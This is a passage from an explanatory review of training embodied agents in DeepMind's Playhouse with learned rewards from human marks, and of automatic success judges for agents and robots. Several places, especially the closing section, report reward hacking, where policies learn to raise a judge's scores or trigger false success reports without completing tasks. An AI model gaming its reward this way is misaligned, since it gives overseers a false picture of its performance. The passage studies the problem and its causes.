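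The main text's formula also lacks the term for unmarked spans. That term penalises any change in utility between marks, and its strength is set by a constant C, whose value the team did not publish. It makes the loss lowest when the utility steps up or down at marks and stays level between them. Without it, the utility could drift up or down between marks, and an agent could collect reward without making progress.

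IBT therefore treats the absence of a mark as information, which TAMER did not. This is reasonable for raters who had to review the whole recording, but if a rater overlooks a useful step, the model learns that the step was worth nothing.

### The tissue roll

Suppose a setter asks the solver to put a tissue roll in the bathtub. The solver picks up the roll, drops it on the floor, picks it up again and puts it in the bathtub. A rater marks the pick-up, the drop and the final placing. The utilities below are invented.

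| Moment | Utility | Mark just before it | Loss for this step | Reward for this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction arrives | 0 | | | |
| The roll is in the solver's grip | 1.2 | Positive | 0.26 | +1.2 |
| The roll is on the floor | 0.4 | Negative | 0.37 | −0.8 |
| The roll is in the bathtub | 2.0 | Positive | 0.18 | +1.6 |

The first loss is −ln σ(1.2 − 0) = −ln 0.77 = 0.26. If the network had got the order wrong and given the second moment a utility of −1.2, the loss would have been 1.46.

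The reward for each step is the change in utility, U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ). The three rewards sum to 2.0, the last utility minus the first, because the utilities in between cancel. An agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping the roll if each drop returns the utility to its value before the pick-up. Here the pick-up adds 1.2 and the drop removes only 0.8, which leaves a net reward of 0.4, and nothing in the loss prevents this. Training leaves out every pair of non-consecutive moments in the table because each has marks of both kinds between them, so it never directly compares the start of this episode with its end.

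Under this formula, the size of the reward reflects how consistently raters call an event progress, and doesn't directly measure how much progress it was. If raters mark one kind of event as positive nine times in ten and as negative once, the loss on those marks is lowest when the utility rises by ln 9, or about 2.2. If they split six to four, the best rise is ln 1.5, or about 0.4. Picking up the only duck in the room may therefore produce a larger reward than setting a cup down "near" someone, because raters will disagree about whether the cup is near enough.

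### What else went into the reward model

The marks alone provided little training signal for a network of this size. MIA received 3.75 observations a second, so a five-minute episode has 1,125 observations, of which 14 carry a mark. The team gave the reward model the same architecture as the agent, with one more output for the utility, and started it from the weights of an agent already trained by cloning. They also trained it to predict human actions and to tell matching images and instructions from mismatched ones, giving each of these losses the same weight as the loss on the marks. The team found that the two extra losses helped but did not publish figures for the gain.

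The team also turned some episodes into wrong examples. With probability 0.33, the software either swapped the setter's instruction for one from another episode in the batch or replaced something the solver had said. A solver that fetches a duck, for example, has failed if the instruction was to count the chairs. The paper doesn't explain how the marks changed in these episodes, but presumably what had been progress now counted as error. These examples stop the model from rewarding competent-looking movement regardless of the request. Replacing speech probably produces noisier examples than swapping instructions, because solvers' answers were so short that a borrowed "yes" will sometimes be correct.

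In the published examples from episodes held out from training, the reward model behaved sensibly. When a setter asked for a row of yellow fruits, the reward rose as the agent picked up a yellow fruit and as it put the fruit down, and fell when it grabbed a red one. When the team replaced the correct answers in one episode with wrong ones, the reward turned negative, though less so for plausible answers than for nonsense. These few selected cases illustrate what the model could do, but they don't measure how often it did so.

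The team also tried predicting the marks directly. They replaced the model's utility output with a classifier that chose between "positive", "negative" and "no mark" at every step, taking the previous mark into account. During reinforcement learning, a mark was sampled from these predictions at each step, and the agent received a reward of 1, −1 or 0 respectively. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained by cloning alone but significantly worse than agents trained on IBT.

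The team did not test why, but timing is one likely reason. The classifier has to predict the exact step at which a rater clicked, and about 79 steps in 80 have no mark, whereas IBT only needs a mark to fall somewhere between two moments. A single mark in the middle of an otherwise unmarked minute separates more than 12,000 pairs of observations. Drawing rewards at random also adds noise that a smooth utility does not have.

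### Marks that all count the same

The team acknowledged that its method treats every mark as equally important. If each mark changes the utility by 1, a solver given the orange duck instruction earns 3 for picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and putting the duck on the shelf. A solver that does the first two but then leaves the duck on the floor earns 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and one that stands still earns 0, though the setter would call both of these failures.

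This kind of partial credit helps in training because it shows a weak agent which failure came closer, while full success still earns the most. The problem arises when a serious error is penalised as lightly as a trivial one. Breaking off halfway through a task gets one negative mark, and so does knocking over a cup while completing it. The network can learn different sizes for different events, but the loss tends to make those sizes reflect how consistently raters mark an event, as the split over the cup showed, and raters cannot mark one mistake as worse than another.

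In later work on robots, Cao and colleagues describe how simply adding up gains and losses can misjudge progress. In their example, a robot has finished six of nine stages in assembling a model aeroplane and drops a screw during the seventh. A running sum of small gains and losses would stay close to its level before the drop, although the robot has to start the stage again. A long enough failure would bring the sum below six ninths, removing credit for stages that are still complete. They therefore mark the boundaries between stages, so that a drop resets only the current stage. In *HELP* (2026), annotators give each marked moment a signed value, so a dropped object can be penalised more than a hesitation.

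Both remedies were harder to apply in the Playhouse. Stage boundaries require a list of stages, which nobody had for requests that setters made up on the spot. Cabi and colleagues had discarded signed values because of inconsistent scales, and using them here would bring back that problem. Equal weights were a defensible choice for 5 million quick clicks, but the resulting reward measures severity badly.

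### Steps that look like mistakes

IBT also relies on raters to recognise progress that looks like a mistake. A solver asked to put a ball in a full box may first have to take out a teddy, but the guidance's examples of errors include picking up an object that nobody mentioned. They also include wandering into a room other than the bedroom, yet the solver has to go to the pantry first if the orange duck is there. The team warned that agents may become reluctant to take a step that raters often mark as a regression, "even if it is the only way" to reach the goal.

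Such a mark does not lower the sum of rewards. If removing the teddy lowers the utility from 0 to −0.8 and finishing the job raises it to 2.0, the total is still 2.0. But agents discount later rewards. *World Potential Model* (2026) compares two episodes that end equally well, one of which briefly loses its progress and regains it. With a discount of 0.9, the steady episode is worth 1 and the interrupted one 0.91. The Playhouse agent used a discount of 0.96 per step, at 3.75 steps a second. Unless other rewards come in between, a gain of 2.8 no longer makes up for the loss of 0.8 if it arrives more than about eight seconds later, which is a short time in a house with several rooms.

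How often raters made this error is unknown. Unlike a trainer who watches live, they could run the video forward and see that the trip to the pantry had ended with the duck. But in hindsight, a sensible search that finds nothing looks like aimless wandering. Some evidence also suggests that people judge behaviour by more than its immediate result. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that people's choices between short clips follow differences in regret better than differences in total reward. Regret is how far the behaviour falls short of the best that was possible. A necessary detour has no regret, so a rater who judged this way would not mark it as a mistake. However, those results concern comparisons between clips, and the Playhouse raters had written examples that favoured marking such a detour as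 a mistake.

The team suggested also collecting judgements over longer interactions. This might identify detours that help only later, but the team noted that feedback could then become scarce.

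## Reinforcement learning against the learned reward

The reward model could score an agent's response to any request a person made in the house, but the team needed a supply of requests to train an agent on those scores. Practising live with people was still impractical. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the team considered learning only from a very large store of recorded episodes, or training a second agent to imitate setters, but it mostly used setter replay, as it had in 2020.

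### The training loop

The agent started with weights trained by behavioural cloning and the matching loss. It then practised with replayed setters, and its reward at each step was the change in the reward model's utility, rₜ = U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ).

The team gave the agent one new part, a small network that estimates the value V of the current situation, meaning the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. The estimate shows whether an action turned out better or worse than expected:

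advantage = rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ).

Suppose a solver is asked to put a tissue roll in the bathtub, and its current situation has a value of 1.0. It picks up the roll, receives a reward of 1.2 and reaches a situation with a value of 0.9. With γ = 0.96, the advantage is 1.2 + 0.86 − 1.0 = 1.06, so training makes picking up the roll more probable. If the solver then drops the roll, receives a reward of −0.8 and returns to a value of 1.0, the advantage is −0.8 + 0.96 − 0.9 = −0.74, so training makes dropping it less probable.

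The computers that ran the houses used slightly outdated copies of the agent. The learning algorithm, V-trace, corrects for this by giving less weight to actions that the newest version would be less likely to take than the older copy. It also combines the advantages of several successive steps.

Each update used 96 sequences from recordings of people and 96 from the agent's own practice, each 50 steps long. The agent therefore kept learning to copy people while it learned from the reward. The team added up the training signals with these weights:

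| Training signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying human movements | 1 |
| Copying human words | 5 |
| Matching images to instructions | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning on movements | 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on words | 0.1 |
| Estimating value | 1 |
| Penalty for drifting in when to speak | 0.001 |

The penalty in the last row is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current policy and the cloned policy it started from. The team found that only one component of the policy needed it, the one that decides at each step whether to say anything. Suppose the cloned agent would speak with a probability of 0.01 at some step and the current agent with a probability of 0.2. The divergence is

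0.2 ln(0.2/0.01) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.99) = 0.43,

which adds 0.00043 to the loss. If the current agent's probability were still 0.01, the penalty would be zero.

The team did not explain why the decision whether to speak needed special protection. One likely reason is that agents seldom speak, so a few lucky or unlucky remarks can greatly change how often they do. Imitating people also constrains that decision, but only in situations that people reached.

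### A horizon of about seven seconds

A common measure of how far ahead an agent looks is 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.96 this gives 25 steps, and a reward 25 steps away keeps 36% of its value.

The 2022 agent kept MIA's rate of 3.75 observations a second, reported in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, so 25 agent steps last 6.7 seconds. That rate is consistent with the simulator's step rate. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports 3,600 simulator steps in a two-minute episode, or 30 a second, and one observation every eight simulator steps gives 3.75 a second.

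A horizon of seven seconds is ten times that of the 2020 agents, which used a discount of 0.9 and 15 steps a second. It is still short compared with the 39 seconds that one instruction took people on average.

The team's stated aim was to maximise the change in utility over the whole episode, U(x_T) − U(x₀), which is what the rewards add up to without a discount. With a discount, the sum of future rewards from a moment well before the end of the episode is approximately

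(1 − γ)[U(x₁) + γU(x₂) + γ²U(x₃) + …] − U(x₀).

The first part is a weighted average of future utility, with 64% of the weight on the next 25 steps. Early in an episode, the utility at the end has almost no weight. The agent therefore learns to raise its utility soon and keep it high.

Reinforcement learning teaches the agent to complete requests quickly. A reward loses half its value for every 17 steps, or 4.5 seconds, of delay, so fetching a cushion 4.5 seconds sooner doubles the reward's value at the start. Cloning doesn't favor speed in this way because it also copies people's pauses and detours. The agent trained with both methods, the BC+RL agent, completed requests faster than the cloned agent.

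The other effect is short-sightedness. Suppose a setter asks one of the team's test questions, "Is there a musical instrument in play room", while the solver is elsewhere. Let a correct answer raise the utility by 1 and a wrong one lower it by 1. If the solver takes 20 seconds to walk there and look, the certain reward of 1 is worth 0.96⁷⁵ = 0.047 when it sets out. A guess that is right 55% of the time is worth 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 immediately. The discounted reward favours guessing, although the person would rather wait 20 seconds for the right answer. Continued cloning reduces the tendency to guess, since people usually went and looked.

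The team worried that agents would be short-sighted because raters may mark only the progress that is easy to judge at the time. The discount is a second cause of short-sightedness, and would remain one even if every mark were right. It also complicates the proposal to collect judgements over longer interactions. A reward that arrives a minute later keeps only 0.01% of its value, so the discount would have to rise to about 0.996 for such judgements to have much influence.

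### The same reward on unfamiliar episodes

During training, total reward per episode rose steadily from the cloned agent's level. It rose about as much in replays of episodes held out from training, so the team concluded that its agents were not overfitting to particular episodes and instructions.

The match between the two curves is good evidence that the agent had not just memorised where the duck was in a recorded house. It does not show that the reward was right, because the same reward model scored both sets of episodes. If the model gave full reward for bringing a pillow when the setter had asked for a teddy, an agent that learned to exploit this error would earn that reward in familiar and unfamiliar houses alike, and the curves would still match.

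The reward model itself could also have overfitted. Comparing its predictions with raters' marks on held-out episodes would test for that, but the team published only a few selected examples. The best evidence that the reward was broadly right came from tests that did not use the reward model.

### Results outside the reward model

On the Position probe, the first such test, the cloned agent stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates. From that point, further cloning did not help, while adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate, so extra training time alone cannot explain the gain. The BC+RL agent also beat the cloned agent on the other five probes, although it had never trained on any of the coded checks.

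The team then tested its agents on the harder, 162-situation version of the Standardised Test Suite. The BC+RL agent, with 71 million parameters, did significantly better than a cloned agent of the same size. It also did better than a cloned agent with 165 million parameters, so feedback improved performance more than using a network over twice the size did.

In live sessions, people judged the BC+RL agent successful 89% of the time, again significantly more often than the cloned agent. The paper gives this as 93% of the human success rate in two places and 92% in two others, and DeepMind's blog post also uses 92%. A ratio close to 92.5% could round to either, and both figures imply that people succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent therefore failed about three times as often as people did, which is easy to miss when the result is given as a share of human performance.

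The tests measure different things, and their agreement makes it unlikely that the agent had mainly learned to exploit the reward model. But a rising success rate does not rule out some exploitation. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open a drawer using a fixed reward model. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. The Playhouse team reported success rates and completion times without sorting the failures by type, so it could have missed a similar change among the remaining failures.

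The risk depends partly on how a reward model is used. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 methods and argued that a reward model must be more accurate the more strongly training optimizes against it. Choosing the best of several finished attempts only requires the model to rank them correctly. Rewarding an agent at every step is the most demanding use, because training steers the agent towards any situation the model overrates. The Playhouse team rewarded its agent at every step, although continued cloning weakened the optimization against the model.

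### Scaling the agent and its reward model

The team repeated the training with networks of 5, 18, 71 and 165 million parameters. At every size, the BC+RL agent did better than the cloned agent on the test suite and on two probes, Position and Colour. Its performance kept improving up to the largest size.

The team had not been sure they would get this result. Researchers had found that networks improve smoothly with size when they learn from fixed datasets, but had rarely found this when agents learn by trial and error. The Playhouse training also combined several losses with a separate reward model, and measured success as a yes or no.

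The experiment does not show which network needed to be larger, because the team enlarged the cloned agent, the reward model and the agent in training together. A larger agent may learn more from the same reward, and a larger reward model may make fewer mistakes. Training a large agent with a small reward model, and a small agent with a large one, would have distinguished these explanations.

### Coded rewards and people's requests

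The team also trained agents by reinforcement learning on the six probe tasks, rewarding them when the coded checks detected success. These agents did well on the probe tasks but poorly on the 162 situations that people had devised. The team presumed that the agents could not generalise to the variety of things people ask for.

The team described these agents as struggling to interact with people. Its evidence comes from the test suite, where people had written the requests and rated the videos, so it includes no live conversation.

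The two groups of agents also differed in both their rewards and their tasks. One group trained on a reward learned from people's judgements and practised the varied requests of human setters, while the other trained on coded rewards and practised six templates, such as "Put X next to Y". The second group's poor results may therefore reflect the narrow range of tasks as much as the coded checks. Training an agent on the learned reward with only the six templates would have helped to separate these explanations, but the team did not report doing so. In practice, relying on coded checks also narrows the range of tasks, because a team can write checks for only a limited number of them.

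Later work suggests that the range of tasks matters a good deal. After imitation, the agent in *SIMA 2* trained on coded rewards for a much wider set of tasks. To find tasks, the developers put people into random moments of the games and asked them to suggest things to do. They also ran their coded checks over recordings of human play to find more, and removed those that a person could not finish in time. The agent improved on the first SIMA by about as much on tasks that needed human judges as on tasks that code could check. Some of that gain came from building the agent on a Gemini model, so it is unclear how much the coded rewards contributed, but the result shows that an agent trained partly on them can do well on requests that only people can judge.

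### Larger gains for movement than for answers

Feedback improved the 2022 agent's movements much more than its answers. The team did not explain the difference, though it suggested borrowing ideas from work on text-based dialogue agents.

The weights in the training loss are one possible cause. Reinforcement learning had half the weight of cloning for movement, but only a fiftieth for words (0.1 against 5). The signals differ in size, so these ratios do not measure influence directly, but they suggest that the agent's speech stayed much closer to imitation than its movement did. The team needed a penalty on when the agent spoke, which suggests they may have chosen the low weight for words because stronger reinforcement damaged its language.

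The reward model may also have scored answers less accurately than actions. When a solver puts a book on a chair, the last few images usually show whether it has succeeded. To score the answer "three" to a question about the number of candles, the reward model has to find and count the candles in the images the solver has seen. The reward model shared the agent's architecture and starting weights, so if the agent counted poorly, the reward model probably did too.

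Movement also offers more opportunities for feedback than speech. A solver carrying out an instruction can earn reward for finding the object, picking it up and taking it to the right place, whereas a question usually has one short answer, and the speech itself gives no sign of progress towards it.

### Why the reward goes out of date

A reward model learns from recordings of behaviour that people have marked. As the agent trains, its behaviour changes and it reaches situations that appear rarely or never in those recordings. The team therefore called rewards learned from people "local". They are useful only near the policy whose behaviour people judged, so people need to mark new recordings as training proceeds.

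If a reward model learns about towers from an agent that seldom stacks more than two objects, raters will have marked many first steps, such as placing one book on another, but few leaning towers of four objects. When an improved agent starts to build such towers, the model has few examples from which to predict whether adding another object counts as progress.

More marks on the old agent's behaviour would not necessarily solve this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analysed the problem for language models. They assumed that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly. The training procedure then has to accept errors somewhere, and it makes them smallest where the data are. Let θ° be the best parameters for judging the original policy's answers and θ\* the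 best for judging the current policy's. If L is the average error on the current policy's answers, then

L(θ°) ≥ L(θ\*).

The two are guaranteed to be equal only if the policy has not changed. Even if unlimited human comparisons of the original answers brought the model to θ°, the gap would remain.

Developers of language models usually limit the problem by penalizing divergence between the current policy and the original one. This keeps the model's answers close to those that people compared, but it also limits how much the model can improve. The Playhouse agent had this kind of penalty only on its decisions about when to speak. Continued cloning kept the rest of its behaviour close to human behaviour, which was also in the reward model's training data.

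Ackermann and colleagues proposed retraining the reward model on the old comparisons, with more weight on those that resemble the current policy's answers. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the weight is

w = π_new(a) π_new(b) / (π_old(a) π_old(b)).

If the old policy gave the two answers probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, and the new one gives them 0.03 and 0.02, the weight is 0.0006/0.0004 = 1.5. Alternating this reweighting with further training gave better results than standard methods on a summarisation task and a chatbot task, without new human labels.

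The method would be hard to apply in the Playhouse, because the possible error grows with the largest weight. A five-minute episode contains 1,125 decisions, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of all of them. If the new policy made each recorded action 1% more probable, the episode's probability would rise by a factor of more than 70,000. A few recordings would then outweigh all the others. Collecting new episodes with the improved agent avoids this problem. Christiano and colleagues had also already found that gathering feedback throughout training stops an agent from exploiting weaknesses in its reward.

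### Two rounds of building towers

The team tested the repeated cycle on one kind of request, "Ask the agent to build a tower". Setters decided what the tower should be made of or where it should stand. The team recorded 55,000 episodes of people making such requests of the cloned agent, collected marks on the episodes, and trained a reward model, which was used to train the first BC+RL agent for the task. The team then recorded and marked another 66,000 episodes with that agent, trained a reward model on both sets, and trained a second agent.

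The team evaluated the agents on a test suite made only of tower requests. DeepMind published the success rates:

| Solver | Tower episodes behind the reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned agent | none | 28% |
| BC+RL agent, round 1 | 55,000 | 57% |
| BC+RL agent, round 2 | 121,000 | 72% |
| People | – | 61% |

The first round removed 40% of the cloned agent's failures, and the second removed 35% of the remaining failures. By the second round, the agent outperformed the average person who took the same test. The team did not report an expert score for towers.

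For each round, the team restarted both the reward model and the agent from the cloned agent's weights. The first agent, a better builder than the cloned one, therefore contributed to the second only through 66,000 recordings of its successes and failures.

Those recordings may have helped because they came from a better agent, or because the second reward model learned from more than twice as many episodes as the first. To tell the two explanations apart, the team would have had to record another 66,000 episodes with the cloned agent and train a second agent on them. The team acknowledged that it did not yet know how performance depends on the amount of data, or how best to alternate training and data collection.

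The two rounds took a lot of human time for a single skill. If the episodes lasted the usual five minutes, people spent about 10,000 hours as setters, which is about two-fifths of the length of the entire Playhouse imitation dataset. Raters then had to review the recordings. The team also mentioned preliminary experiments on asking the agent to name objects and linked them to the smaller gains on questions, but the sentence introducing them breaks off before giving a result.

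The recordings from each round also supply examples of realistic failure, which reward models often lack. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, tested three recent reward models for robots. In one recording, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, yet all three models' scores kept rising. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy attributed such errors to a shortage of recorded failures, which robotics researchers tend to filter out.

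Robotics has since adopted a similar cycle. *π\*₀.₆* (2025) describes a robot model that learned to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. Its developers started with imitation, then collected the robot's own attempts, feedback on them and human corrections, and retrained the model in batches. People still had to judge the attempts and reset the scene. The developers also noted that the robot explores little, mostly trying small variations on what it already does, which is reasonable only if imitation already produces sensible actions. The Playroom team had made the same case for a behavioural prior in 2020.

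### Practising with a trained setter

Because of the limits of setter replay, the team also made a first attempt to replace the recordings with a setter agent. They gave it the same architecture as the solver, trained it by cloning on recordings of human setters, and then kept its weights fixed while a solver practised with it and learned from the reward model.

Such a setter is useful only if its requests make sense, can be carried out in the house, and vary enough to teach the solver something. The solver trained with this setter matched its replay-trained counterpart everywhere except on the 162 hard situations.

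One likely reason is that a cloned setter tends to make requests in the same proportions as the people it copied, and most of those requests were easy. Its training did not encourage it to find out what the solver did badly. The reward model may also have been less reliable with this setter, because it had learned from episodes in which a person gave the instructions. The team did not test either possibility.

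SIMA 2's developers used a Gemini model as the setter, prompting it to suggest tasks that the agent could probably complete from its current position. They also gave it the results of regular evaluations so that it could focus on weak skills. In the Viking game ASKA, the agent at first struggled with a crafting menu unlike any in its training games. The Gemini setter kept assigning tasks that used the menu, a second Gemini model scored the attempts, and the agent eventually learned to craft. After this practice, it got further in the game than before, building a shelter within an hour by following a person's instructions.

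## Models that judge in place of people

A setter agent could supply requests without human help, but people still had to watch and rate the episodes. The team had looked for a way to automate the rating since 2020, because every new agent needed its own set of rated episodes. The scripted probe tasks needed no raters, but the team expected them to match people's intuitions less as tasks became more complex. The appendix to *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* lists three uses for an automatic judge: removing poor human recordings before imitation, choosing training settings, and supplying a reward for reinforcement learning.

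### The evaluation model of 2020

The team's evaluation model estimated the probability that a solver had succeeded. Its inputs were the setter's instruction and 32 frames, spaced evenly from the instruction to the end of the episode. An image network turned each frame into a vector, and a transformer combined the frames with the words.

The model learned from raters' verdicts on people carrying out instructions. People succeeded in 93.27% of these episodes, so a model could reach 93.27% accuracy by always answering "success". To discourage this, the team filled each training batch with equal numbers of successes and failures. It also measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. A model that always answers "success" has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

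The team extended the matching loss to whole episodes. They paired videos of successful episodes with instructions from other episodes and trained the model to reject these pairs. This added examples of failure to a dataset that had few and improved the model's validation score by 3.38%.

| Episodes | Judge | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Evaluation model | 82.17% |
| Best 2020 agent | Evaluation model | 62.47% |
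| People and agents | Additional human raters | 90.24% |

The model was much worse at judging the agent, probably because it had trained only on people. Human setters ended an episode soon after the solver succeeded, whereas agents' episodes ran for a fixed time, so an agent's success came earlier in the video. Agents presumably also fail in ways that people rarely do. The model had some indirect help with agents, because the team chose its best version using a score that weighted human episodes and episodes from two earlier agents equally.

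An early version of the judging model for questions was less accurate and overestimated the agents' success. The team thought this was because the human recordings contained few wrong answers.

### Correct rankings from unreliable verdicts

The team also compared the model's predicted success rate for each agent with the rate raters had given it. The predictions fitted well, with a trend line close to the one where the two rates are equal. They accounted for 92.3% of the variation in the raters' success rates (R² = 0.923).

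This may seem inconsistent with a balanced accuracy of 62.47%, when tossing a coin gives 50%. However, a judge can pass some failures and fail some successes, and the two kinds of error cancel out in the average. The following figures are invented, with 1,000 episodes for each agent:

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that succeeded | 200 | 600 |
| Successes that the model passed | 100 | 420 |
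| Failures that the model passed | 100 | 180 |
| Success rate according to the model | 20% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 62.5% |

The model ranks the two agents correctly and gets both success rates exactly right, but it misjudges 360 of the stronger agent's episodes.

These errors matter little when the team is choosing between agents, because the choice does not change how the agents behave. They matter more when the model's output is a reward, because three in ten of the stronger agent's rewarded episodes would be failures. Training might average out random mistakes, but if the model regularly passed one kind of failure, such as lifting a toy next to the right one, the agent could learn to fail in that way.

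R² also depends on how much the agents differ, and the 2020 agents ranged from almost random to fairly capable. If their actual success rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an R² of 0.923 would leave typical errors of about 7 points. The model could then probably detect the 10-point gain from setter replay, but it could not reliably detect a 3-point gain.

The team left training agents against this model to future work. By 2022 the team had a different kind of reward model, the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model, which learned from marks within episodes.

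### A vision-language model as success detector

A model that judges agents in the Playhouse has to handle requests that nobody made while it was training. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model pretrained on large amounts of images and text would do this better than a purpose-built one. Felix Hill and Jessica Landon worked on both this paper and the 2020 project.

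The researchers turned the judgement into a yes-or-no question about a video clip, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo further on 546,887 Playhouse episodes of movement tasks, including agents' attempts at the Standardised Test Suite, with raters' verdicts. They adjusted the parts of Flamingo that process images and left its language layers unchanged. The purpose-built detector had a similar design to the 2020 evaluation model.

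| Test episodes | Purpose-built detector | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out episodes of the training tasks | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| New agents attempting the training tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New agents attempting new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

The figures are balanced accuracies. People reached about 88%, and both detectors came close to that on tasks like those in training, even with new agents. They did far better than the 2020 model, which reached 62.47% on its best agent. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but training on agents' attempts as well as people's probably helped.

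The new tasks, such as hitting a candle with a pillow or arranging objects in a square, used words missing from the training data. The purpose-built detector did no better than chance on them. Flamingo did somewhat better, at 59.3%, which suggests that some of its earlier knowledge carried over. But that score is a poor basis for a reward, and without the extra training on Playhouse episodes, Flamingo was close to chance even on the training tasks.

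The rule for combining clips also makes longer failed episodes more likely to be counted as successes. Each clip covered about seven seconds, and an episode counted as a success if the detector answered yes to any of its clips. Episodes in the training data averaged close to three clips. If the detector wrongly answered yes to 5% of clips from failed episodes, with independent errors, it would pass 14% of failed episodes with three clips, but 89% of failed five-minute episodes, which have about 43 clips.

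Du and colleagues also tried the detector on a robot arm that inserted and removed gears. A purpose-built classifier labelled insertions of the large gear with 99.1% balanced accuracy, and Flamingo with 95.0%. For each model, the researchers trained a policy by behavioural cloning on the demonstrations it labelled successful. The policies succeeded in 33% and 30% of 100 trials, respectively, so the difference in accuracy hardly mattered when the models were used only to select demonstrations. When the researchers moved the camera, the purpose-built classifier's accuracy fell to 50.9% and Flamingo's to 89.7%. They wrote that the effects of wrong labels needed more study before anyone used such a detector as a reward.

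### Gemini scores SIMA 2's attempts

*SIMA 2* (2025) uses a general-purpose model as the judge. One Gemini model sets the agent's practice tasks, and another scores the video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The scoring instructions cover whether the agent completed the task and whether it did so directly, without unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.

The developers adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores matched people's choices between pairs of attempts in a small dataset. This required far less human work than the 5 million marks used for the Playhouse reward, because Gemini could already interpret video and language.

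The agent trains on its scored attempts, the improved agent makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. The main text describes the training only as training on scored experience, so it does not show whether the agent mainly copies its best attempts or also learns to avoid its worst.

The developers first tested the loop on a fixed set of tasks in the Viking game ASKA, so that changes in the tasks could not affect the result. The agent initially scored 50 or more on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it reached that score on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played the game for at least several hours. It learned, for example, to put out a campfire.

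In a second test, the agent practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

The Gemini judge supplied both the training scores and the results. If it overrated some kind of behaviour, the agent could have learned that behaviour and appeared to improve in both new and familiar scenes. The trained agent also built a shelter in ASKA under a person's instructions, which is a partial check because errors in the judge's scores are unlikely to explain it. But this was only one game, and the Genie 3 results had no comparable check.

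### Final scores and step-by-step scores

By November 2026, Liang and colleagues had compared 27 automatic judges for robots on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Nineteen were specialised robot evaluators, and most of the others were general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Annotators recorded which parts of the task were complete at each moment, and withdrew credit when a completed part came undone.

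The best evaluators were good at ranking whole attempts. When GPT-6.1 Sol, the decision model Jev 1.14 and the specialised Flora-Rewarder scored several attempts at the same task, each gave the most complete attempt the highest final score at least three-quarters of the time. A random choice would have picked it less than half the time. For three evaluators, full successes were about twice as common in the top-scoring tenth of attempts as among all attempts.

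Step-by-step scores were much less reliable. In one video, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocked the shelf over after 19.6 seconds and lost all its progress. Only five of the nine evaluators shown for this example lowered their scores, and two ended with higher scores than before the accident.

GPT-6.1 Sol detected 24% of setbacks when it received the video as a sequence, and 74% of the setbacks it reported were real. When it compared pairs of frames instead, it detected 36%, but 33% of the setbacks it reported were real. About nine in ten changes in the videos were advances, so a program that always reported progress outperformed half of the specialised single-camera evaluators on a measure that gave advances and setbacks equal weight.

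Many evaluators learn from successful demonstrations, in which later frames show more progress. Researchers often test them on the same kind of recording by measuring how closely their scores follow elapsed time, so an evaluator that tracked only time would get a perfect result. The evaluator from *RoboReward* (2026), which grades attempts from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.81 with elapsed time but detected only 4% of setbacks. It was still among the best at selecting successful attempts.

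When elapsed time and real progress diverged, nearly two-thirds of the evaluators tracked time more closely than progress on most videos. They were also better at detecting dropped objects than misplaced ones, since a robot that neatly puts an object in the wrong place appears to be making progress, and detecting the error requires checking the destination against the instruction. None of the evaluators could indicate that the camera did not show enough to judge.

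The inter-temporal model had a better basis for detecting setbacks because it had learned from moments marked as errors as well as those marked as progress. The Playhouse team published no overall detection rate, so it is unknown whether the model detected more setbacks than the 2026 evaluators.

### Policies that exploit a learned reward

Reward hacking is when a policy raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It often begins with ordinary mistakes by the judge. In one example from *RoboReward*, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robots, gave full marks to a video that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel, not clearly placed on it. In another, it gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer.

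Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to exploit such mistakes. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), researchers trained a simulated agent on an assembly task using only a vision-language model's scores. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. The model often reported success too early, and the agent learned to produce the situations that led to these false reports.

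*SOLE-R1* (2026) found the same pattern when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward. Most failed policies had learned to raise the predicted progress without solving the task. A judge trained specifically for robot videos usually identified the task correctly as unfinished, but its rewards were sometimes too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from. All the judges tended to miss brief events and give moderate scores when objects were close together or lined up but the task was incomplete.

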